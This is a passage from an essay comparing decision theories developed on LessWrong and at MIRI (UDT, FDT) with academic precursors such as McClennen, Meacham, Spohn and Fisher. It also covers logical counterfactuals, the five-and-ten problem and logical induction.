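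A LessWrong reader cited Fisher's paper in an early discussion of TDT and said that the theory had existed since about 2002. Drescher replied with a counterexample in which the predictor bases its forecast on a snapshot of the universe taken before the agent is born. Nothing that shapes her dispositions at the critical point can affect this forecast, so under Fisher's rule she takes both boxes. Under TDT she takes only one, because the forecast still depends on the computation she runs. The reader suggested moving the critical point back, if necessary to the beginning of time. Fisher's rule would then recommend taking one box, but it is hard to see how the beginning of time could be a natural opportunity to shape anyone's dispositions.

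Yudkowsky also objected that Fisher needs another decision theory to choose the best disposition. He wanted a theory that gives the right answer in one step, without the agent first asking what sort of agent to be.

### Choosing a plan

Edward McClennen's *resolute choice*, developed at length in his 1990 book, is a theory about plans. A puzzle by Gregory Kavka illustrates the idea. A scientist will pay an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, the agent intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scan will check her intention, and if she has it, she gets the money whether or not she later drinks. Once the scan is over, she has no reason to drink, and if she foresees this, she can't form the intention.

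A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will want later and considers only plans she would then carry out, so she gives up the money. A resolute chooser can plan to drink because, at noon, she will treat the plan as settling whether to drink. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988) connects resolute choice with Gauthier's theory, and separates Gauthier's claim that a cooperative disposition is rational from his account of what makes an agreement fair.

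Under resolute choice, an agent values a plan as she would if she had to make all her choices at once, and sticks to the plan she prefers. She uses the beliefs she had when she made the plan, but need not rank plans by their expected utility. If she had planned, before the forecast, to leave the $1,000 behind, she would do so on seeing two full boxes. But an agent who first hears of the game when she sees the boxes has no earlier plan to follow.

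Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* removes this limitation. He proposed it in reply to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who defend standard decision theory and discuss a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10.

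Each extra piece makes Eve slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so under both CDT and EDT she accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could have bound herself in advance, she could have taken the first hundred pieces and stopped, for a total of nearly 1. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that Eve does badly because she cannot bind herself, and that her decision theory is not at fault.

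Meacham replies that Eve in fact can't bind herself, and that a different rule would have kept her in Eden anyway. She should choose the act to which she would have bound herself if she could. His formula evaluates a comprehensive strategy, CS, which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w).

The sum runs over possible worlds w. The agent's initial utility for w is iu(w), and ic(w : CS) is her initial probability for w on the supposition that she follows the strategy. This probability can be evidential or causal, as in the two standard theories.

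In the transparent case with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, under the evidential version, always leaving the $1,000 has an expected value of $990,000, and always taking both boxes has an expected value of $11,000. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million. She also pays in counterfactual mugging under the same formula, because she still uses the initial probabilities of heads and tails to compare strategies.

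Under the causal version, the timing of the forecast matters. Meacham points out that a CDT agent who can bind herself will still take both boxes if the predictor made the forecast before she was born. Drescher used this case against Fisher.

In footnote 34, Meacham discusses cohesive theories as more than a counterexample. He says the agent still uses what she has learned, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief. Dai's urn example illustrates the same point about UDT. Meacham also considers the complaint that an agent should choose by her current beliefs. He replies that if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory prescribes, the complaint assumes what it needs to prove.

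Meacham is less sure which initial beliefs to use. Using an agent's first beliefs seems arbitrary, so he prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. The choice can change what she should do, since an agent whose initial beliefs already include what is in the boxes takes both even under the evidential version. The theory can also prescribe a bad act for someone who won't follow her own strategy. A drinker who likes the company at her local bar would do best to go there and stay sober, so under the theory she should go even though she expects to drink.

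Meacham's footnote ends with a "global" version that assigns a strategy to every possible agent and ranks these assignments by expected value. It appeared in 2010, the year Dai changed UDT to choose whole policies. In Dai's two-button puzzle, the best global strategies have one copy press A and the other press B. But Meacham's version assumes that all agents follow their assigned strategies, however they reason, whereas a UDT agent expects others to do their part only to the extent that their choices depend on the same computation as its own.

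### One-boxing as a causal decision theorist

Wolfgang Spohn kept CDT but changed the causal diagram of Newcomb's problem. He had been, in his words, "an ardent two-boxer" since 1976. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) argues that causal decision theorists have left out the state of mind in which the agent decides. He calls a diagram that includes it a *reflexive* decision graph.

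In the toxin puzzle, the agent's decision before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and her drinking the next day. If she evaluates the decision by all its effects, the $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way, with the agent's decision causing both the forecast and her taking one box. A diagram that leaves out the decision would need an arrow from the act back to the forecast, as though the act could change the past. Spohn explains this arrow as a trace of the omitted common cause.

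The philosopher Ellery Eells had already looked for a common cause of the act and the forecast, but he placed it before the decision. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires then learns nothing more about the forecast from her act, so she takes both boxes. Spohn illustrates the difference with a variant of the smoking lesion problem. The usual version, in which CDT permits smoking, matches Eells's diagram. In the variant, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, so the agent should not have the desire, and if she is rational she won't smoke.

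Newcomb's agent seems to decide only when she reaches the boxes, long after the forecast, which is a difficulty for Spohn's account. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to taking one box all along and may discover this when she deliberates, much as people find that they have always believed there are no polar bears in Africa. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, interprets the proposal as advice to bind oneself to one-boxing before knowing that any such problem will arise. In Schwarz's view, an agent who has done this no longer decides anything at the boxes and just carries out her plan.

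Spohn's argument would support taking one box in the transparent case if the agent had already committed to doing so. If she decides only after seeing the million, her decision comes too late to cause the forecast, and under CDT she should take both boxes.

### The absent-minded driver

Economists had meanwhile reached similar questions through a problem about memory, which Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. In the problem, a driver's route home has two exits that look the same. He gets a payoff of 0 if he leaves at the first exit, 4 if he leaves at the second, and 1 if he passes both. At an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed another.

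Before he sets out, he can choose only a probability p of continuing, which will apply at both exits. He reaches the second exit and leaves there with probability p(1 − p), and he passes both with probability p². The plan is therefore worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1.

Now suppose that he has adopted this plan and reaches an exit. He was certain to reach the first exit and had a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so he gives a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. If he reconsiders p for the rest of the journey, its value is

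3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3. He has learned nothing unexpected, yet he now wants to change his plan. If he always reasoned this way and used p = 1/3, his average payoff would be only 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in 1997 that the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him and should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, then continuing now has an expected payoff of 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, and leaving now has an expected payoff of 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Because the payoffs are equal, he has no reason to abandon the plan, but no positive reason to follow it either.

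Under UDT, the driver receives the same input at both exits, so he knows that a single output will determine what he does at each. He chooses the probability p of continuing that maximises 4p − 3p², which is 2/3, without first updating on having reached an exit.

The economists had both parts of this answer, but in separate arguments. In Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, one choice determines what the driver does at both exits, but he makes it only after updating. The original plan needs no update, but Aumann and his colleagues justify keeping it by treating the choice at the other exit as outside the driver's control. Dai discussed the problem on LessWrong and later recalled that a 1997 paper he had cited there contained an idea similar to updatelessness, although its authors didn't like the idea.

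### Had anyone combined the parts?

After publishing his list of open problems, Dai remarked on LessWrong that none of his ideas had gained a following or been rediscovered in academia, and he asked how big academia's blind spots were. A commenter named Sylvester replied that it was unclear how far UDT differed from McClennen's resolute choice or Meacham's cohesive decision theory, and also pointed to Fisher and Spohn. Another commenter noted that an introductory Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry covers resolute choice, and suggested that academics might ask how big LessWrong's blind spots were.

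Dai replied that the components had academic counterparts, but that apparently nobody had combined them before MIRI's researchers published their work. He agreed that Meacham's theory seemed equivalent to an updateless form of EDT or CDT. He thought he had probably come across Meacham's and Spohn's papers and forgotten them, and noted that both had appeared after his own post.

The table compares the theories by component:

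| Theory | Which beliefs does it plan from? | Does it evaluate a rule instead of an act? | Does the predictor's calculation depend on one's own? | Transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | Those held on adopting the disposition | Yes, a disposition | No | Both boxes, as there is no agreement |
| McClennen | Those held on making the plan | Yes, a plan | No | One box if she had planned it |
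| Fisher | Those that apply at the critical point | Yes, a disposition | No | One box, unless the forecast came too early |
| Meacham | Initial beliefs | Yes, a strategy | No | One box on the evidential version |
| Spohn | Those held when deciding | No, a decision and its effects | No, but the decision can cause the forecast | One box only with an earlier commitment |
| UDT1.1 | Prior beliefs | Yes, a policy | Yes | One box |
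| FDT | Prior beliefs | Yes, the output of a function | Yes | One box |

Sylvester was right that close counterparts existed. Meacham's theory matches UDT1.1 on the first two components, while McClennen's is a looser match because it depends on what the agent actually planned. Dai's claim also holds for the theories compared here, since none of them combines prior planning with the idea that two calculations can depend on each other without a causal link.

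But the remaining difference between Meacham's theory and UDT or FDT is small. Sylvester suggested that Meacham's theory would be roughly equivalent to FDT if it used Spohn's version of CDT. Dai describes his original UDT as evidential, and an agent who follows the evidential version of Meacham's theory will usually make the same choice as UDT, provided she believes that the prediction correlates with her strategy. Dai added an explanation of this correlation, in which the agent is a program that the predictor may be running. That explanation still depends on UDT's unspecified "mathematical intuition".

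Dai's evidence did not fully support his claim that the combination was new. He assumed that MIRI's researchers had searched the literature and would have told him of anything very similar, and that referees would have objected to a new name for an old theory. But *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, credits "related ideas" to Spohn, Meacham, Gauthier and unnamed others, without mentioning Fisher or McClennen there. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, complained that it neglected such precursors.

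### What the online writers took from academia

The online writers' citations show that they borrowed a good deal from academics, especially decision problems. They all drew on Newcomb's problem, and Dai took the absent-minded driver from economists. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adapts its title problem from Gibbard and Harper. In it, Death has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo and will be waiting for him there. Under CDT, whichever city the man expects to choose, he has reason to go to the other.

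They also borrowed formal tools besides Pearl's interventions and Joyce's theorem. Levinstein and Soares take their model of choice from Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, and they use Lewis's charge that EDT amounts to "managing the news". Their account of how a follower of CDT might deliberate about Death comes from Joyce, who built on work by Brian Skyrms. Levinstein is an academic philosopher, so some of these borrowings may reflect his reading more than MIRI's.

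These count as transfer because the writers name what they took and then use it. Similarity between two theories isn't enough to show transfer. Meacham and Dai both told agents to choose based on their initial beliefs, but neither is likely to have learned this from the other. The journal received Meacham's paper in 2008, and a draft is dated 20 May 2009, almost three months before Dai's post. Dai posted his theory before the paper appeared and doesn't remember seeing it at the time. Both men wanted agents to get the benefits of a commitment they had no chance to make, and the rule "do what you would have committed to" is a natural answer.

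Spohn had presented a first version of his argument in April 2003, so he didn't get it from LessWrong. Fisher's paper was available before TDT, but its reception on the forum suggests that people there had already worked out their own view before they learned of the paper.

Gauthier's influence on LessWrong is harder to determine. His book had been in print for more than twenty years when the forum opened, and his ideas could have reached it through other authors without anyone citing him. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post, discusses an "Eliezer-Gauthier methodology", using Yudkowsky's first name. The label shows that someone on the forum knew Gauthier's work and noticed its resemblance to Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky started from it.

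## Reasoning about a calculation having a different result

An agent who follows FDT compares what would happen if her decision function returned different outputs. But a mathematical function has only one output for a given input. If her function returns "one box" in Newcomb's problem, the claim that it returns "two boxes" is false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 7337", and could not have been true. Online writers call a claim about what would follow from such a falsehood a *logical counterfactual*. Philosophers call it a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose "if" part is impossible.

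When an agent is a deterministic program with known code and a known input, the code and input determine what it will do, so all but one of the options it considers are mathematically impossible. Most counterfactuals don't raise this problem. Someone who wonders what would have happened if a bridge had been closed is imagining something that could have happened. A person can usually think about her own choices in the same way, because she doesn't know exactly what goes on in her head.

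Yudkowsky and Soares first write their theory with an operator called "true", which takes a mathematical sentence and gives the agent's probabilities if that sentence were true. It could give, for example, the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operator, so their formula needs a diagram supplied in advance. For Newcomb's problem, the diagram must already contain an arrow from the function's output to the predictor's forecast. This arrow records the answer to a logical counterfactual but provides no method for finding it.

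They also consider avoiding the problem by having the agent ask, "What if I used a different decision function?" She would estimate how well she would do with each function on a list and copy the best one. An agent can run a different function, but the predictor has modelled the one she actually uses, which is the function that searches the list. For the prediction to change with her choice, she has to imagine this function giving an output that it doesn't give, which is the same impossibility as before.

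They consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation must be impossible. The comparison is only partly reassuring. A mathematician who asks what would follow if a conjecture were false doesn't yet know whether it is false, whereas an agent may already have worked out what she will do and still need to evaluate the options she won't take.

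### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency*, a survey by two MIRI researchers, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), shows how badly an agent can go wrong here. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent is a program, A, and its surroundings are another program, U. If A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 10. Each program can refer to the other's code. A follows three instructions:

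1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

The program looks safe. There seems to be no way to prove that $5 is the better choice, so one would expect A to take $10 by default. But in formal logic, "if … then" is true whenever its "if" part is false, whatever comes after "then". Logicians call such statements vacuously true. The table gives the truth values of three conditionals:

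| Conditional | If A in fact returns 5 | If A in fact returns 10 |
|---|---|---|
| If A returns 5, then U returns 5 | True | Vacuously true |
| If A returns 10, then U returns 0 | Vacuously true | False |
| If A returns 10, then U returns 10 | Vacuously true | True |

Let P be the statement "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0". Suppose P has a proof and A searches long enough to find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. A doesn't return 10, so the second half is vacuously true. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

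A has access to both programs' code, so it can carry out this argument itself. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that",

□(□P → P) → □P.

So P is provable. Given enough time, A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Each step is valid and P is true, so A wouldn't find an error by thinking longer. A has proved that it would get nothing by taking $10, but this is true only because A doesn't take $10. A could just as well prove that taking $10 would bring $10, but under its instructions that proof would have no effect. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P "spurious".

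A different search rule helps only in simple cases. Suppose the agent searches for a proof that gives a value to both choices, starting with the shortest proofs, and takes the bill with the higher value in the first one it finds. It takes the $10, because the proof that each bill is worth its face value is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the surroundings become more complicated. If U is replaced by a convoluted program that provably behaves the same way, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

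Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. Under EDT, if an agent is certain that she will take $5, the probability of any outcome given that she takes $10 is 0 divided by 0. A common suggestion is that she should never be completely certain, since a cosmic ray might always disturb her circuits.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which this small doubt doesn't help. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would have done, and she then needs a medical check-up that costs $1,000. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence that a ray had hit her, so she would expect to lose $900 ($1,000 − $100). She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief about herself.

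Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally choose at random, so that she learns from experience what each option leads to. This works only if she can't predict when she is about to experiment. Demski and Garrabrant object that acting at random can have different results from acting on purpose. In their example, an agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read her source code. A theft committed at random might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or regards it as a one-off. But if she were disposed to steal whenever it benefited her, she wouldn't get the job. Her experience of random thefts would therefore mislead her about the results of deliberate ones.

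They are puzzled that people take the $10 without any trouble, yet nobody has managed to write down how people do it. They aren't worried that intelligent machines will really choose the smaller bill. With the right diagram, a follower of FDT would also take the $10, since an arrow runs from the output of her function to the amount she receives. But the person who drew the diagram has then done the hard part. An outside observer can easily divide the world into an agent and the surroundings that respond to her, but the agent herself can't observe what her surroundings would do in response to acts she never takes.

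### Philosophers on impossible suppositions

David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) gives the best-known philosophical account of counterfactuals. Roughly, "if A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A holds in no possible world, Lewis counts the conditional as true whatever C is. On his account, then, it is true that if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, a working calculator would show 7337, and also true that it would show 12. One of Lewis's reasons is that a conditional should be true whenever its "if" part logically implies its "then" part, and a contradiction implies everything.

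FDT can't work with conditionals like these. If the agent's function in fact returns "one box", then on Lewis's account it is true both that she would get $1,001,000 if it returned "two boxes" and that she would get nothing if it did, so she can't rank two-boxing against one-boxing. Program A made its mistake because of the same kind of vacuous truth.

Daniel Nolan argued in *Impossible Worlds* (1997) that some counterpossibles are false. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible. In Nolan's example, if Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and it seems plainly false that they would have. To allow for this difference, Nolan adds impossible worlds to Lewis's possible ones and asks what holds in the nearest worlds where the "if" part is true. He suggests that every possible world is nearer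 to ours than any impossible one, which leaves the truth values of ordinary counterfactuals unchanged.

FDT could use Nolan's framework if someone supplied the right measure of nearness. That measure would have to place worlds where the agent's function returns "two boxes" and the predictor forecasts two boxes nearer than worlds where the function returns "two boxes" but the forecast stays the same. Nolan's suggestion doesn't rank one above the other, because both kinds of world are impossible. Logic doesn't settle the ranking either, since an impossible world may break any logical rule, including the rule that a function and its exact copy give the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares left open the problem of how to rank these worlds.

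Timothy Williamson defends Lewis's view. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he imagines having answered "11" to the question "What is 5 + 7?" while believing that he answered "13". Williamson thinks that reflection undermines our inclination to say that he would have got the sum wrong if 5 + 7 were 13, and to deny that he would have got it right. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. So on that supposition, if he had given no right answers, he would have given one. In later work he attributes this inclination to a rule of thumb by which people who accept "if A, then C" automatically reject "if A, then not C". The rule is sensible when A is possible but unreliable when it isn't.

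Williamson's argument is about what conditionals mean, and a decision theory could define its own kind of supposition instead. Yudkowsky and Soares take this view of the scenarios an agent imagines, which they compare to notes on scratch paper. But an agent who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 still has to stop drawing consequences before she reaches 0 = 1, and she needs a rule for where to stop.

The online writers knew that philosophers had worked on this. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "counterpossibilities" in a sense they credit to the philosopher Daniel Cohen, and they refer readers to six works on the subject, including one by Lewis but none by Nolan or Williamson. They did not take from the philosophers any theory that would fill the gap in their own.

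### Schwarz's three objections

Schwarz published much of his referee's report on the FDT paper in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He didn't think philosophers had any good model of supposing something impossible. FDT needs one, and he gave three reasons why this is a serious problem.

His first objection starts from proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together, and adds 1. The result would be a prime larger than the largest. Mathematicians accept every step of this reasoning, including the contradiction at the end. If supposing that FDT returns a different output works in the same way, every conclusion follows from it, including that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square.

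But mathematicians don't always treat impossible suppositions like this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who asks what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A mathematician might reply that there would be non-modular elliptic curves, which is more informative than saying that anything follows. So there seems to be a kind of supposition from which only some conclusions follow, although the example doesn't show how it works.

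Schwarz's second objection, which concerns probability, applies to any selective kind of supposition. An agent who supposes that FDT returns "two boxes" must remain certain of basic arithmetic, because if she were unsure whether 0 equals 1, she couldn't evaluate anything. But basic arithmetic may entail that FDT does *not* return "two boxes". She would then be certain of basic arithmetic and also certain that something it entails is false, which violates the laws of probability.

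This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem on expected utility applies to FDT as well as CDT. Joyce assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she makes a supposition. If they don't, his theorem doesn't give FDT the general support it gives the standard theories. Real people are never fully coherent about mathematics, so incoherence doesn't necessarily make FDT useless. But FDT's defenders would need another argument for ranking acts by expected utility under suppositions that make an agent's probabilities incoherent.

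The third objection is about what else should stay the same when we imagine a different output. When people imagine that someone struck a match at noon, they usually keep the morning as it was and work out what would have happened next. "FDT returns this output for this problem" doesn't describe an event at a particular time or place, so there is no earlier history to keep fixed. Schwarz asks whether FDT's outputs for other problems should change too.

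Suppose an agent who would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem is deciding whether to tip a waiter she will never see again. She imagines FDT returning "don't tip". If she must also imagine it returning "don't pay the driver", FDT may imply that she should tip because otherwise she would die in the desert. The version of FDT that chooses whole policies helps a little, because it fixes the outputs for all possible observations in a problem at once. But it doesn't settle what happens in unrelated problems or to other agents whose functions only resemble hers.

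Demski and Garrabrant discuss such partial resemblance. They consider the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over her exact copies and much less over agents that are only similar, but they don't know how this would work. Newcomb's predictor may well be a case of partial resemblance, since her model of the agent need not use the agent's own code. FDT's calculations use 99% as the probability that the forecast would match an output the function never gives. But the predictor's record shows how often she is right about what people actually do, so applying the same figure to the impossible case requires an account of logical counterfactuals.

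Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that she is the *kind of agent* who chooses a certain act. That supposition is possible, because such agents could exist. It works fairly well when a predictor has studied the agent's character, since the predictor would have noticed if she had been different. It works less well in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. If the agent imagines only herself as different, the other player is no longer her copy. She has to imagine that both are different, and the supposition by itself gives her no reason to.

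### Is causal decision theory any better off?

Defenders of FDT can reply that CDT relies on Pearl's interventions, which nobody has fully defined either. An intervention is supposed to change one variable without disturbing the mechanisms that govern the others, which is hard to explain without using the idea of a cause. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that CDT needs a diagram of causes as an input, so they see nothing wrong with giving FDT a diagram too.

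The two theories are in a similar position on definitions but not on evidence. A medical researcher can toss a coin to decide who gets a drug, then see whether the patients who got it recover more often. If they don't, she has reason to remove the arrow from drug to recovery in her diagram. No experiment can make a function return a different output for the same input. A programmer can edit the code, but then she is running a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference. They credit Pearl with a compelling account of how to discover causal structure through observation and experiment, and say their own formula rests on "shakier philosophical foundations" because nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence.

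They also argue that followers of CDT imagine impossible things, such as a perfect predictor making a mistake. And a deterministic agent can physically perform only one act, so anyone who objects that she can't control her function should also object that she can't control her act.

Schwarz says that when causal theorists ask what would happen if an agent took one box, they can imagine that her decision function returns "one box". He denies that they have to imagine her act changing while the function's output stays the same. In his view, the causal theories of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly don't involve impossible suppositions, and Pearl's probably doesn't either.

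His answer is incomplete for a program with fixed code and a fixed input, because that function can't return "one box". A causal theorist has to imagine that the machine is running different code or that its hardware fails. Both are possible, but she doesn't need to choose between them, because the contents of the opaque box stay the same either way and CDT favours taking both boxes. FDT's ranking depends on whether the predictor's calculation changes together with the agent's. The reply therefore shows that CDT has foundational problems too, but FDT's recommendations depend much more directly on the missing definition.

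### Logical induction

An agent can be uncertain about what her program will return until she has worked it out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, though it seems easier to model than supposing something she knows to be impossible. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A statement can't be more probable than something it entails, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure about the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated it. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

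Garrabrant and colleagues, all at MIRI, devised a method that avoids it. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a separate process slowly adds to a list of proved theorems. They interpret each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%.

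A trader is a program that decides which shares to buy and sell each day. It must run in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders can depend on the market's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't make the orders jump.

On a given day, a trader's shares and cash have a value under each way of assigning "true" and "false" to the sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if, over time, the lowest of these values never falls below some fixed amount while the highest grows without limit. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

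An algorithm can compute such prices. For any one trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" as the days go by, and sets the prices so that the supertrader can't exploit them.

Most proofs about logical inductors show that prices can't be unreasonable in a particular way by describing a trader who would get rich if they were.

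Suppose a sentence has been proved but its price stays below 90 cents. A trader can buy one share a day and gain more than 10 cents on each, so the trader's profits grow without limit. The price of every provable sentence must therefore approach $1.

Suppose a price never settles and keeps moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back. A trader who buys low and sells high gains more than 20 cents a share each time. The trader has to limit its purchases, because if it bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, its possible losses would grow without limit and it wouldn't count as exploiting the market. Garrabrant and colleagues use a trader that never holds more than one share, and conclude that every price converges.

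A price also can't fall to zero unless the sentence can be disproved. If it did, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It would spend no more than $1 in total, but the number of shares it owned would grow without limit. So would their possible value, since the sentence might still be true.

A logical inductor can also learn patterns before anyone has proved the relevant theorems. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. Logical inductors learn accurate probabilities for statements about their own prices while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

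Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen features that earlier writers had wanted in a theory of mathematical uncertainty. Their algorithm has the first twelve. They designed it only to be computable and to prevent traders from exploiting it, and they prove that the other ten features follow. But most of the guarantees apply only in the long run, and prices may take an extremely long time to become reasonable. The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and can't choose which questions are worth working on. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

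### Why the prices don't settle logical counterfactuals

The sixteenth feature on the list is that a good reasoner should give sensible answers to counterpossible questions. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's performance on this "interesting but unclear". This may be because of how the algorithm's traders make money.

Suppose a program faces Newcomb's problem and will in fact return "one box". Before the result is known, a share in "the program returns 'two boxes'" costs 2 cents, and so does a share in "the program returns 'two boxes' *and* the predictor's program fills the box". Dividing the second price by the first gives a probability of 1 that the box is full if the program takes both boxes. With a reliable predictor, this probability should be close to 0.

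A trader who notices the mistake can buy a share in the first sentence and sell a share in the second, at no net cost. If the program returned "two boxes" and found the box empty, the trader would gain $1. But the program returns "one box", so both shares are worthless and the trader gains nothing. Traders therefore make no lasting profit by correcting a probability that depends on a false supposition. Once the theorem-prover proves what the program returns, both prices go to zero and the criterion no longer usefully constrains their ratio.

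Traders could learn from a long series of similar problems if the program sometimes took both boxes. This is random exploration again, and the security guard's case shows how it can mislead.

Even a reasonable ratio would only give the probability of a full box *given* that the program returns "two boxes". That suits Dai's evidential approach but not FDT, which requires knowing what depends on the function's output. Prices can also reflect mere correlations, and nothing in the criterion separates these from dependence.

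Later work also treats the problem as open. Soares co-wrote *Logical Induction*, but a year later he and Yudkowsky still had no definition of the conditional probabilities that an evidential version of FDT would need. Garrabrant led the work on logical induction, and in 2019 he and Demski still listed logical counterfactuals among the major open problems in decision theory.

### Logical omniscience in philosophy

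Philosophers, statisticians and logicians objected to logical omniscience long before MIRI existed, and Garrabrant and colleagues cite many of them, going back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Dogramaci 2018) explains and develops an influential proposal that Ian Hacking made in 1967. Under the usual rules, a person must give every logical truth a probability of 1. If two claims can't both be true, she must also give "one or the other is true" a probability equal to the sum of their probabilities. Hacking suggested that she needs to obey the first rule only when she knows that something is a logical truth, and the second only when she knows that the two claims exclude each other.

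Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open which probabilities she should have before she knows. In their market, prices have to follow any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from, whether or not anyone has proved it. They still describe their approach as close to Hacking's in spirit, because both respond to a problem with *Dutch book* arguments. Philosophers often use these arguments to defend the laws of probability, by showing that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. But a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that she doesn't can also set up such bets, so only a logically omniscient person is safe. Hacking, and later Ellery Eells, called for a weaker standard. The logical induction criterion is weaker because it protects only against bookmakers who work in polynomial time.

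In 1983, Daniel Garber asked how old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. Because they were already certain of the anomaly, a standard Bayesian can't use it to raise the theory's probability. Garber proposed that scientists in such cases learn a logical fact, that the new theory implies the old observation. This requires that they were uncertain about the implication beforehand, so he treated "the theory implies the observation" as a single sentence with its own probability. Garrabrant and colleagues cite him and put the use of old evidence last on their list, but here too they call their own results unclear.

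The debt to the logician Haim Gaifman is more direct. In 1964 he showed that probabilities assigned to sentences are fully coherent if provable sentences have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the probability that one of two mutually exclusive sentences is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices meet these conditions in the limit, then use Gaifman's theorem to conclude that the limit is coherent. This is a clear import from academia, since their proof depends on a theorem they name.

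Gaifman also proposed that as a reasoner sees more and more instances of a universal claim, her confidence in the claim should approach certainty. No computable method can satisfy this condition and also be coherent in the limit, so logical induction does not satisfy it.

Dogramaci's solution, like logical induction, starts from Hacking and proposes norms for how beliefs should change as a person acquires proofs. But he denies that even a perfectly rational person would try to become certain of every logical truth. Following the philosopher Gilbert Harman, he thinks people should avoid cluttering their minds with conclusions they have no reason to care about. A logical inductor, by contrast, approaches certainty about every provable sentence, however trivial. Dogramaci doesn't include logical induction among the three responses to the problem that he compares, and the similarities don't show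 that he had read the MIRI paper, since both proposals draw on Hacking.

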